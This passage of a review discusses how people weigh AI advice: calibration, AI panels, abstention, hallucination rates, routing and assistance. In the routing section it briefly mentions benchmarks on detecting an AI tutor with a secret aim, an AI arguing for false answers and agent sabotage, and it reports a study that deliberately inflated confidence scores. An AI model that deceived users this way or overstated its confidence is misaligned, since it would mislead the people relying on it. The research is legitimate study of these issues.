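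The value of an AI's second opinion depends on how hard the question is. In the opening example, the AI's agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right on an easy question, but no evidence on a hard two-option question, where the AI agrees with right and wrong answers equally often. A group that has learned to trust the AI's agreement on easy questions would therefore be wrong to do the same on hard ones.

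### When several AIs agree

People often go along with a unanimous group. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants made an obvious visual judgment after everyone else had given the same wrong answer, and they conformed on 37% of trials. People may conform because they take the majority's view as evidence about what is true (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence).

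In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied whether a panel of AIs has a similar effect. Participants worked alone, predicting people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each person gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Every AI was right on exactly 70% of the 50 cases.

On the income and dating tasks, people made better decisions with three AIs than with one, but five gave no clear further benefit. When people disagreed with the majority of five AIs, how often they switched to the majority's answer depended strongly on how the AIs split. The second column shows how often the majority would be right if the AIs' errors were independent.

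| Panel's vote | Majority right, if errors are independent | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 70.0% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI reduced switching clearly on two of the three tasks. On the income task the drop could have been chance.

Agreement among the AIs also led people to give up right answers. When all three AIs gave the wrong answer, people who began with the right one kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one AI agreed with them, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But dissent also made people less likely to follow the majority when it was right. On the income task, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three AIs gave it and 46% of the time when one dissented. Whether a dissenting AI helps therefore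 depends on how often the majority is right.

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people responded partly to evidence and partly to social pressure. Some participants said the majority was more likely to be right, and others said they felt they had to go along with it. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational style did not significantly change how much people relied on them.

The experiment did not vary difficulty or randomly assign whether the AIs agreed on a case, so the cases where they agreed may have been easier. On the income task, people were already more confident in those cases before they saw any advice. Some of the difference between unanimous and divided panels may therefore be due to differences between the cases.

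Agreement among AI advisers is also weaker evidence on hard questions. Suppose three AIs each have the accuracies in the opening example and make independent errors. They all agree on 86% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones. If four in five questions are easy, their unanimous answers are right 97% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on hard questions. Someone who has learned from experience that unanimous answers are nearly always right would therefore trust them far too much on hard questions.

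Disagreement among these AIs would be a useful sign that a question is hard, since they would disagree on 75% of hard questions and only 14% of easy ones. The sign is less reliable with real models, which tend to make the same mistakes. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the two extra advisers would increase the pressure on people to conform without giving them new information.

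### The same advice from people and from AIs

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to imagine they were assistant physicians choosing between two diagnoses. Participants saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. They knew that the symptom and each clinician indicated the correct diagnosis two-thirds of the time, and that each clinician had independent information.

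Every piece of evidence was equally good, so each should have counted the same. Zhong and colleagues estimated the weight people gave to each kind, on a scale where 1 is the weight that probability theory prescribes. Participants gave their own symptom a weight of 1.41, each human clinician 1.00 and each AI clinician 0.87. These weights imply that when two AI clinicians contradicted the symptom, people gave the diagnosis the symptom suggested about a 44% chance, when the correct figure was 33%.

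The preference for human advice was small overall but mattered more when the evidence was balanced. For example, when the symptom and one adviser pointed to one disease and two advisers pointed to the other, people followed the symptom 69% of the time if a human supported it and two AIs opposed it, and 57% of the time if an AI supported it and two humans opposed it. When the evidence strongly favoured one disease, the difference disappeared.

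Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight on human advice as normative influence. But the clinicians were only descriptions on a screen, and participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions said. In a second study, where the advisers' accuracy varied, the preference for humans disappeared and people generally gave advice too little weight.

In the first study, all the diagnoses were equally difficult, although the strength of the evidence varied from case to case. Each clinician was as likely to be right about one patient as about any other, so the correct policy was to give each adviser a fixed weight.

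## Confidence scores and refusals as signs of a hard question

Users who cannot tell which questions are hard for an AI adviser might learn this from the adviser itself. It can attach a number to each answer, such as "95% confident", or hedge in words, such as "I'm not sure". It can also decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. Any of these signals could help people judge how likely the adviser is to be right on a particular question, provided that the signals match the adviser's actual errors and people respond to them sensibly.

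### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the adviser from the opening example answers 80 easy questions with 95% confidence and 20 hard ones with 50% confidence. If it gets 76 of the easy questions (95%) and 10 of the hard ones (50%) right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the adviser shows 86% on every answer. It still gets 86 of the 100 right, so its confidence is again perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the score which answers are 95% likely to be right and which are only 50% likely. The 86% would also be wrong for a different mix of easy and hard questions, whereas separate scores of 95% and 50% would still be correct.

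What the constant 86% lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the right answer has higher confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

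An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the adviser shows 95% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, its 86 right and 14 wrong answers form 1,204 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 760 pairs and the two tie in 404. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.80. The AUC can't reach 1 because the adviser shows the same 95% on the four easy questions it gets wrong as on the 76 it gets right.

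The table also includes a version whose confidence is always 20 points too low. The last column is for a user who knows only that they are right 76% of the time on average and follows the AI whenever its stated confidence is above 76%.

| Confidence shown (easy, hard) | Expected calibration error | AUC | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, 86% | 0 points | 0.50 | 86% |
| 95%, 50% | 0 points | 0.80 | 88% |
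| 75%, 30% | 20 points | 0.80 | 76% |

With the 95% and 50% scores, the user gets the full benefit of matching trust to difficulty without having to judge difficulty. The scores that are too low rank the answers just as well, but a user who takes them at face value never follows the AI. A user who learned to add 20 points to each score would be back at 88%. Users can correct poor calibration if they have enough feedback, but they can't recover information from a score that is always the same.

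Real confidence scores can lie between these cases. In the ship-steering experiment, for example, the aid's scores fell as encounters got harder, but much less than its accuracy did.

### How people respond to confidence labels

People tend to take an adviser's stated confidence at face value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study got about 26% right without help.

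The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated on seven, where it was low for a right answer or high for a wrong one. It was medium on the other five. The second and third rows of the table compare how often people ended with a wrong answer and with a right one, so a figure above 1 means wrong answers were more common.

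| Measure | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Began right, and the advice was wrong | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Began wrong, and the advice was right | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Confidence labels had the largest effect when right advice was labelled low-confidence, and people mostly rejected that advice. Labelling wrong advice high-confidence also did harm, but most people who had started with the right answer kept it.

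The experiment shows that people follow confident advice and discount hesitant advice, but it is weaker evidence about calibration in the usual sense. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, the label revealed exactly whether the answer was right, a level of discrimination no real adviser could offer. The same definition counts every right answer given with low confidence as miscalibrated. The adviser in the opening example is right on half of its hard questions, so if it honestly showed low confidence on all of them, half of those labels would count as miscalibrated. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the gap between 20 points and 2.

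Participants rated advice given with high confidence as more useful than advice given with low confidence (an average of 2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence matched the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who relied on users' ratings would therefore have more reason to make an adviser sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

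### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

If the scores are too high or too low, an obvious remedy is to tell users so. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, people judged 30 more without feedback.

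In the first experiment, participants had no feedback during practice either. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was too high. Most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right. People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice than people with the well-calibrated AI, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the well-calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident AI.

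In the second experiment, participants read before practice whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned the right answer after each practice photograph and saw a summary of accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but this hardly helped them:

| Overconfident AI | Not told | Told, with feedback in practice |
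|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate (accepting wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting right advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People with the overconfident AI became more sceptical of all its advice, whether right or wrong, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Users of the underconfident AI came to trust its predictions less and did not adopt its advice significantly more often, even though they had learned that it was better than its scores suggested and so should have followed it more. The ideal response was to correct the scores by adding or subtracting ten points, but people seem instead to have treated inaccurate scores as a sign that the AI was a poor adviser.

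Li and colleagues combined the warning with feedback, so it is unclear from their results which one lowered trust. Feedback alone probably wasn't the cause, because people with the well-calibrated AI also got feedback and trusted their AI about as much as before. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, and participants weren't randomly assigned between them.

Here, "well calibrated" meant only that the AI's average confidence equalled its average accuracy, a weaker standard than in the logic-puzzle experiment. An adviser that showed 86% confidence on every answer would have met this standard. The results therefore concern the harm done by scores that are too high or too low on average. They don't show how people would respond to an adviser whose scores were right on easy questions and too high on hard ones. That error would do the most to hide a fall in accuracy as questions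 get harder.

### Inflating confidence on purpose

An earlier study, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, NeurIPS 2022), found that confidence scores that are too high can improve decisions. Participants answered two-option questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, which made it less confident on hard questions. The advice was right about 80% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task.

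People often ignored the advice. They moved their answer on a sliding scale after only 35% to 56% of the recommendations, and were more likely to move it when the advice was confident. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the confidence scores that would lead to the best final answers. If *c* is the original confidence in the recommended answer, they showed

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha L+\beta)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

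and let the model choose *α* and *β*. (With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0, nothing changes.) The best *β* turned out to be large, which raises even the least confident advice well above 50%.

New participants then saw either the original or the inflated scores. The inflated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only the paintings and cities tasks, the improvement averaged 5.2 percentage points. People had been underrelying on advice that was usually better than their own answers, so pushing them towards it helped on average.

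But this method makes low confidence a weaker sign that a question is hard. With *α* and *β* both at 1, advice with 55% confidence appears as 77% and advice with 95% as 98%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 21. If the user in the worked example followed the AI on a random half of easy questions and never on hard ones, their accuracy would be 82% when 80% of questions are easy. If the inflated confidence scores led them to follow the AI every time, their accuracy would rise to 86%, even though they would do ten points worse on hard questions. If only 30% of questions were easy, the same change would lower their accuracy from about 68% to 63.5%.

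Vodrahalli and colleagues found something similar in simulations, where inflating the scores helped less when the advice was less accurate. The predicted gain was 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time and 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time. This may also explain why overconfidence did harm in Li and colleagues' experiments. The AI there was right 70% of the time and people working alone 65%, so people had much less to gain from following it more often.

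The paper presents its method as a demonstration, unsuitable for practical use, and says that the altered scores can mislead users. Participants got no feedback on individual questions. Someone who used such an adviser for months might notice that the answers it gave with 77% confidence were right only about half the time, and stop believing any of its scores.

### Confidence in words

Most people who use a language model see only its text, not a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence readers pick up from its text. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o on short trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to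 its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Readers saw the question and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence was therefore a usable sign of where they were likely to fail, but their written explanations left out most of that information. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

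The choice of questions probably widened both gaps. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. This set had more hard questions than usual, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who judged a model by its ordinary performance would have expected too much of it on this set. A wide spread of confidence also makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's scores.

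A second set of experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each one began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' estimates rose with the confidence expressed. Their estimates also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the statements of confidence about nine.

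In these experiments, the phrases were unrelated to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose phrases reflected its confidence by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No reader used a model whose phrases always matched its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on the phrases more or grow tired of them.

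Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked special knowledge of the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an adviser is probably wrong doesn't help people who have no better answer, unless they can look one up, ask someone else or decline to answer.

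### Declining to answer

An adviser that abstains is in effect giving a confidence score with only two levels, and its developer chooses where the line falls. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining earns nothing, then answering pays when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Tests that count only right answers encourage models to attempt every question, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, answering is better than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 80% when the penalty is four times the reward, as in the assembly-line game.

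Refusing hard questions can protect users who trust an adviser equally on every question. If the adviser in the opening example declined every hard question, it would be right on 95% of those it answered, and its users could follow every answer without judging difficulty. In the worked example, where the person is right on 60% of hard questions, the team would reach the full 88% accuracy. But a person who is right on only 45% of hard questions would do five percentage points worse on them without the AI's answers. If the AI instead answered with a stated confidence of 50%, each person could decide whether to follow it, a choice they don't have when it refuses.

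Current models differ greatly in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and divides the wrong answers by the total:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

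In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of giving a wrong answer when it could not give a correct one, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at their highest effort settings.

The chance that a given answer is wrong depends on how much the model gets right as well as on this rate. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The firm also publishes a net score, which adds right answers and subtracts wrong ones. Combined with the other figures, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68%, the highest accuracy listed, but its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on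 about 22%. So roughly 93% of Carbon's complete answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable 5.1's, which means Fable 5.1's users had more need to know which answers to doubt.

These figures give some information about AI difficulty, because the hallucination rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A low rate means that the model usually declined those questions or gave a partial answer instead of a wrong one. But each model fails on a different set of questions, so Argon's 4% and Astra's 59% were not measured on the same ones. A model could also get a rate of zero by declining every question. Its accuracy would then be zero too, which would reveal the problem, but when a model declines only some questions, its hallucination rate and accuracy don't show which of them it would have got wrong and which it declined needlessly. To find out how well refusals mark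 hard questions, a tester would have to make the model answer the ones it declined and see how many it got right.

Artificial Analysis breaks the results down by subject rather than by how hard people find the questions, so they don't show whether models decline more often when a question looks hard to the user. In the older models that Zhou and colleagues tested, avoidance rose only weakly with difficulty. The Artificial Analysis test also measures factual recall, so a model that declines an obscure legal question may still give a confident wrong answer to a problem that needs reasoning.

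Models have become more likely to decline to answer. When the firm introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so that 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers now have some incentive to continue reducing hallucinations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's overall index of model intelligence, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise on the index to fewer hallucinations.

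Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% the same day, while Artificial Analysis put the rate at 51%. Figures this far apart must come from different questions, different definitions or both. A user can't tell from either rate how likely Astra is to be wrong on a particular question.

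## Training, routing and the order of work

Confidence scores and refusals change an adviser's output. Developers and managers can also train users, change when the advice appears, or decide which questions people answer.

### Teaching users where the adviser fails

In the worked example, a person would need about 500 questions to learn from experience that the AI does worse than they do on hard ones. Someone who had already tested both could tell them in a sentence. Teaching people about an adviser before they use it is called onboarding. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated much of this process in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases on which people would rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, and people learn the descriptions as rules. In studies of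 object detection and question answering, this could make teams more accurate. The method requires records of where the AI fails, and those failures must be identifiable from a short description.

General information about an adviser seems to do less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while three others saw two confident assessments, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

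The examples had little effect, and it made no difference whether they showed the AI at its most or least confident. Compared with seeing no examples, the warning about altered photographs changed how well people's ratings matched the AI's accuracy, but only on some benchmarks. The effect may have been limited because the warning didn't identify a kind of lesion that the AI gets wrong, so people had no obvious way to apply it to an ordinary photograph. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

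In a study by Ventura and colleagues, each person saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's accuracy, but only 6% of the variation in trust itself. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed differences in the AI's accuracy between the sets, but the same pattern could appear if they hadn't. If everyone's trust were 70%, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, while those whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off.

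Telling people an adviser's overall accuracy may not help much either. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They described the same AI, which was right about 93% of the time, as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. People's performance did not differ significantly between the three descriptions.

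### When people see the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several "cognitive forcing functions", such as having people answer before they saw the advice. These reduced overreliance in a task about nutrition, compared with showing the AI's explanation straight away. But Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the results combine several designs, so it is hard to tell how well each one worked.

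Kokje and colleagues tested the timing of advice with the face-matching task and an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They pressed the key on 27% of those pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was wrong, people did better on pairs where they had not asked for its answer, but when it was right, they did worse on those pairs.

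People were more likely to follow the AI's answer when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. That is a problem if the adviser is weak on the same questions. If the person in the worked example asked for advice only on hard questions and always followed it, they would be right 74% of the time overall, compared with 76% working alone.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but in some blocks they saw the AI's similarity score for the two faces only if they asked. They asked on 20% of the pairs where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so they had some sense of which answers to doubt. But asking did not significantly improve their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and they did worse when it was right.

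The third experiment tested a second opinion. In one condition, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their minds. The paper's figures imply these rates of correct answers:

| When people saw the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet (their first answers) | 89% | 74% | 88% |
| With the photographs | 94% | 72% | 92% |
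| Only after disagreeing with it | 96% | 62% | 93% |

The overall difference between the two ways of showing advice was not significant, and neither was clearly better than the AI alone. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but makes people miss or reject more good advice. Their conclusion fits the first experiment better than the third, where people who saw advice only after disagreeing ended up with the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. This may be because a message that appears only when the AI disagrees makes people think they have made a mistake. Each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each condition, so the figures in that column are rough.

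### Adjusting support to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the support people received according to how much they trusted the AI. The participants were graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing simulated patients. They answered a question, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

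When doctors without extra support initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore tried giving people reasons to believe the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was above 8.

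Both kinds of explanation reduced the errors they targeted. Most tests used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced rejection of right advice from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 42%. In the tests with the simulated AI, explanations shown every time helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

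These comparisons are weakened because explanations can change people's trust, so the moments of low trust in the two groups may not involve similar people or questions. The main simulated version of the AI was right 71% of the time, about as often as the graduates (67%) and the doctors (74%) working alone, so trust of nine or ten out of ten was usually too high. In the worked example, that much trust is justified on easy questions, where reasons to doubt the AI would mostly lead people away from right answers. The method responds to trust in the adviser as a whole, so it cannot by itself make trust vary with difficulty.

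It also depends on people reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier results instead, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust. None of the methods detected very high or very low trust well.

### Giving advice only where it is likely to help

An adviser could also withhold advice that would probably do harm. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) propose this in *The Value of AI Advice* for experts who make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. Advice can improve such a judgment only by contradicting it, and experts need time to resolve a contradiction. The value of advice therefore depends on whether the AI is right, whether the expert will accept its answer, and how much the expert's time costs.

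A simplified version for two-option questions shows how these factors combine. Suppose the AI is right in a share *q* of disagreements, the person accepts its answer with probability *r* whether or not it is right, and resolving a disagreement costs as much as losing *k* right answers. Advice helps on average when

$$r(2q-1) > k$$

If errors are independent in the worked example, the AI is right in 83% of disagreements on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. A person who accepted its answer in half of these disagreements would gain 33 right answers per 100 disagreements on easy questions and lose 10 on hard ones, before counting the time taken. The AI should therefore give advice on easy questions and withhold it on hard ones, even though people may want it most on hard ones.

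Wolczynski and colleagues built a system that learns when to advise a particular person and what to recommend. It needs data on how accurate and confident that person is and which advice they accept. In simulations based on real data and human behaviour, selective advisers added more value than standard ones. But real users may react to silence in ways a simulation doesn't capture. For example, if the AI gives no advice because its advice is likely to be poor, a user may take its silence as agreement.

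### Sending each question to a person or an AI

Routing means sending each question to whichever source is more likely to answer it correctly. Xu and colleagues tested routing by confidence, and the result, described earlier, was disappointing. Their full collection had 1,886 items from nine sources. For each item they took the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini and the majority answer of up to three people, who could search the internet. The table shows accuracy on the test items:

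| Source | Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need a search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting an AI tutor with a secret aim | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an AI that argues for false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
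| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |

The AI and people did worst on the same four sources. People did better than the AI on only one source, by less than two points.

The researchers left SimpleQA out of the routing test because the AI made so few errors on it. They used 40% of the other 1,586 items to set the routing rules and tested them on the remaining 952. Routing by the best rules produced only about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether routing helped. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 77.8%.

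Xu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the AI's confidence scores. On the three sources about deceptive AI behaviour, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50). But one version of the scores did better, with an AUC of 0.81, among 191 items on which the AI was least confident for each source.

Better scores would not have solved the whole problem, because people also found the low-confidence items hard. Sending all 122 of these items in the test set to people would have slightly lowered accuracy, even with a majority vote.

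The kind of question might be a better guide to routing. In FACTS Search, the 12 items that people got right and the AI got wrong all needed a single fact that was easy to look up. The AI did better when a question required several connected facts. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. The researchers noticed these patterns after seeing the results and have not tested a routing rule based on them.

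### Helping people with the questions the AI finds hard

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's answers on the low-confidence items. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy was 28.4% without this help and 38.3% with it, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority answer improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

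Most of the improvement came from items where the AI's first choice was right. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on those items, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on items where the AI was wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be chance (p = 0.21). People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. The researchers call this overreliance. But on items the AI got wrong, people did no worse than they had without help, whereas people in Shi and colleagues' study who saw an AI's three most likely answers did do worse.

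The suggestions seem to have helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by telling people what to look for in a long text. They did harm on some tedious puzzles that people could have solved with care, because accepting a wrong suggestion let them avoid the work. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

In another condition, the AI divided each question into an average of nine smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, left the rest to a person and then combined the answers. This worked fairly well on multi-step factual questions, where the majority answer was right on 11 of 20 items, compared with nine for people without help and six for the AI alone. The method failed on all 17 items about deceptive behaviour. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation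 about gardening. The AI turned the item into ten questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

The participants were not experts, so specialists might do better, especially on the science questions. GPT-5-mini is also well behind current models. A stronger AI would probably make fewer mistakes, leaving fewer for people to correct.

### A legal task where assistance worked

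People benefited more from AI advice in Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt collection cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Among 188 requests that the court had granted, the researchers found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused them.

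The researchers used GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor has proved the date of the last payment. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and cites the relevant passages in the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
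|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

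The assistant raised students' average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time they spent on each requirement by 26%. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but this advantage averaged about one point and was not significant. Copying the assistant every time would have given them about four-fifths of the gain in accuracy.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistance works best when checking an answer is faster than finding one. The assistant saved the most time on requirements where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. With a citation, they could go straight to the right passage. Similarly, players in the trivia tournament could recognise answers they hadn't been able to recall. But in the student experiment, everyone with access to the assistant saw its citations, so the results can't show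 how much the citations helped. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out, which may have affected the unassisted students more, because they were slower.

The assistant was least accurate on the requirement that students found hardest, but it was still nine points ahead of them. The students therefore never had to learn to ignore its advice on a whole category of question. The result shows that people can work well with an adviser that is somewhat less accurate on hard questions if it remains better than they are, but not that they could manage one whose accuracy falls below their own.

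### Deciding whether to automate or assist

An organisation can let the AI decide, let a person decide alone, or give the person the AI's advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose choosing among these options by measuring how accurately people decide when they see the AI's prediction, at each level of the AI's confidence. These measurements reflect people's mistakes about the AI, so the method does not need a theory of why people make them.

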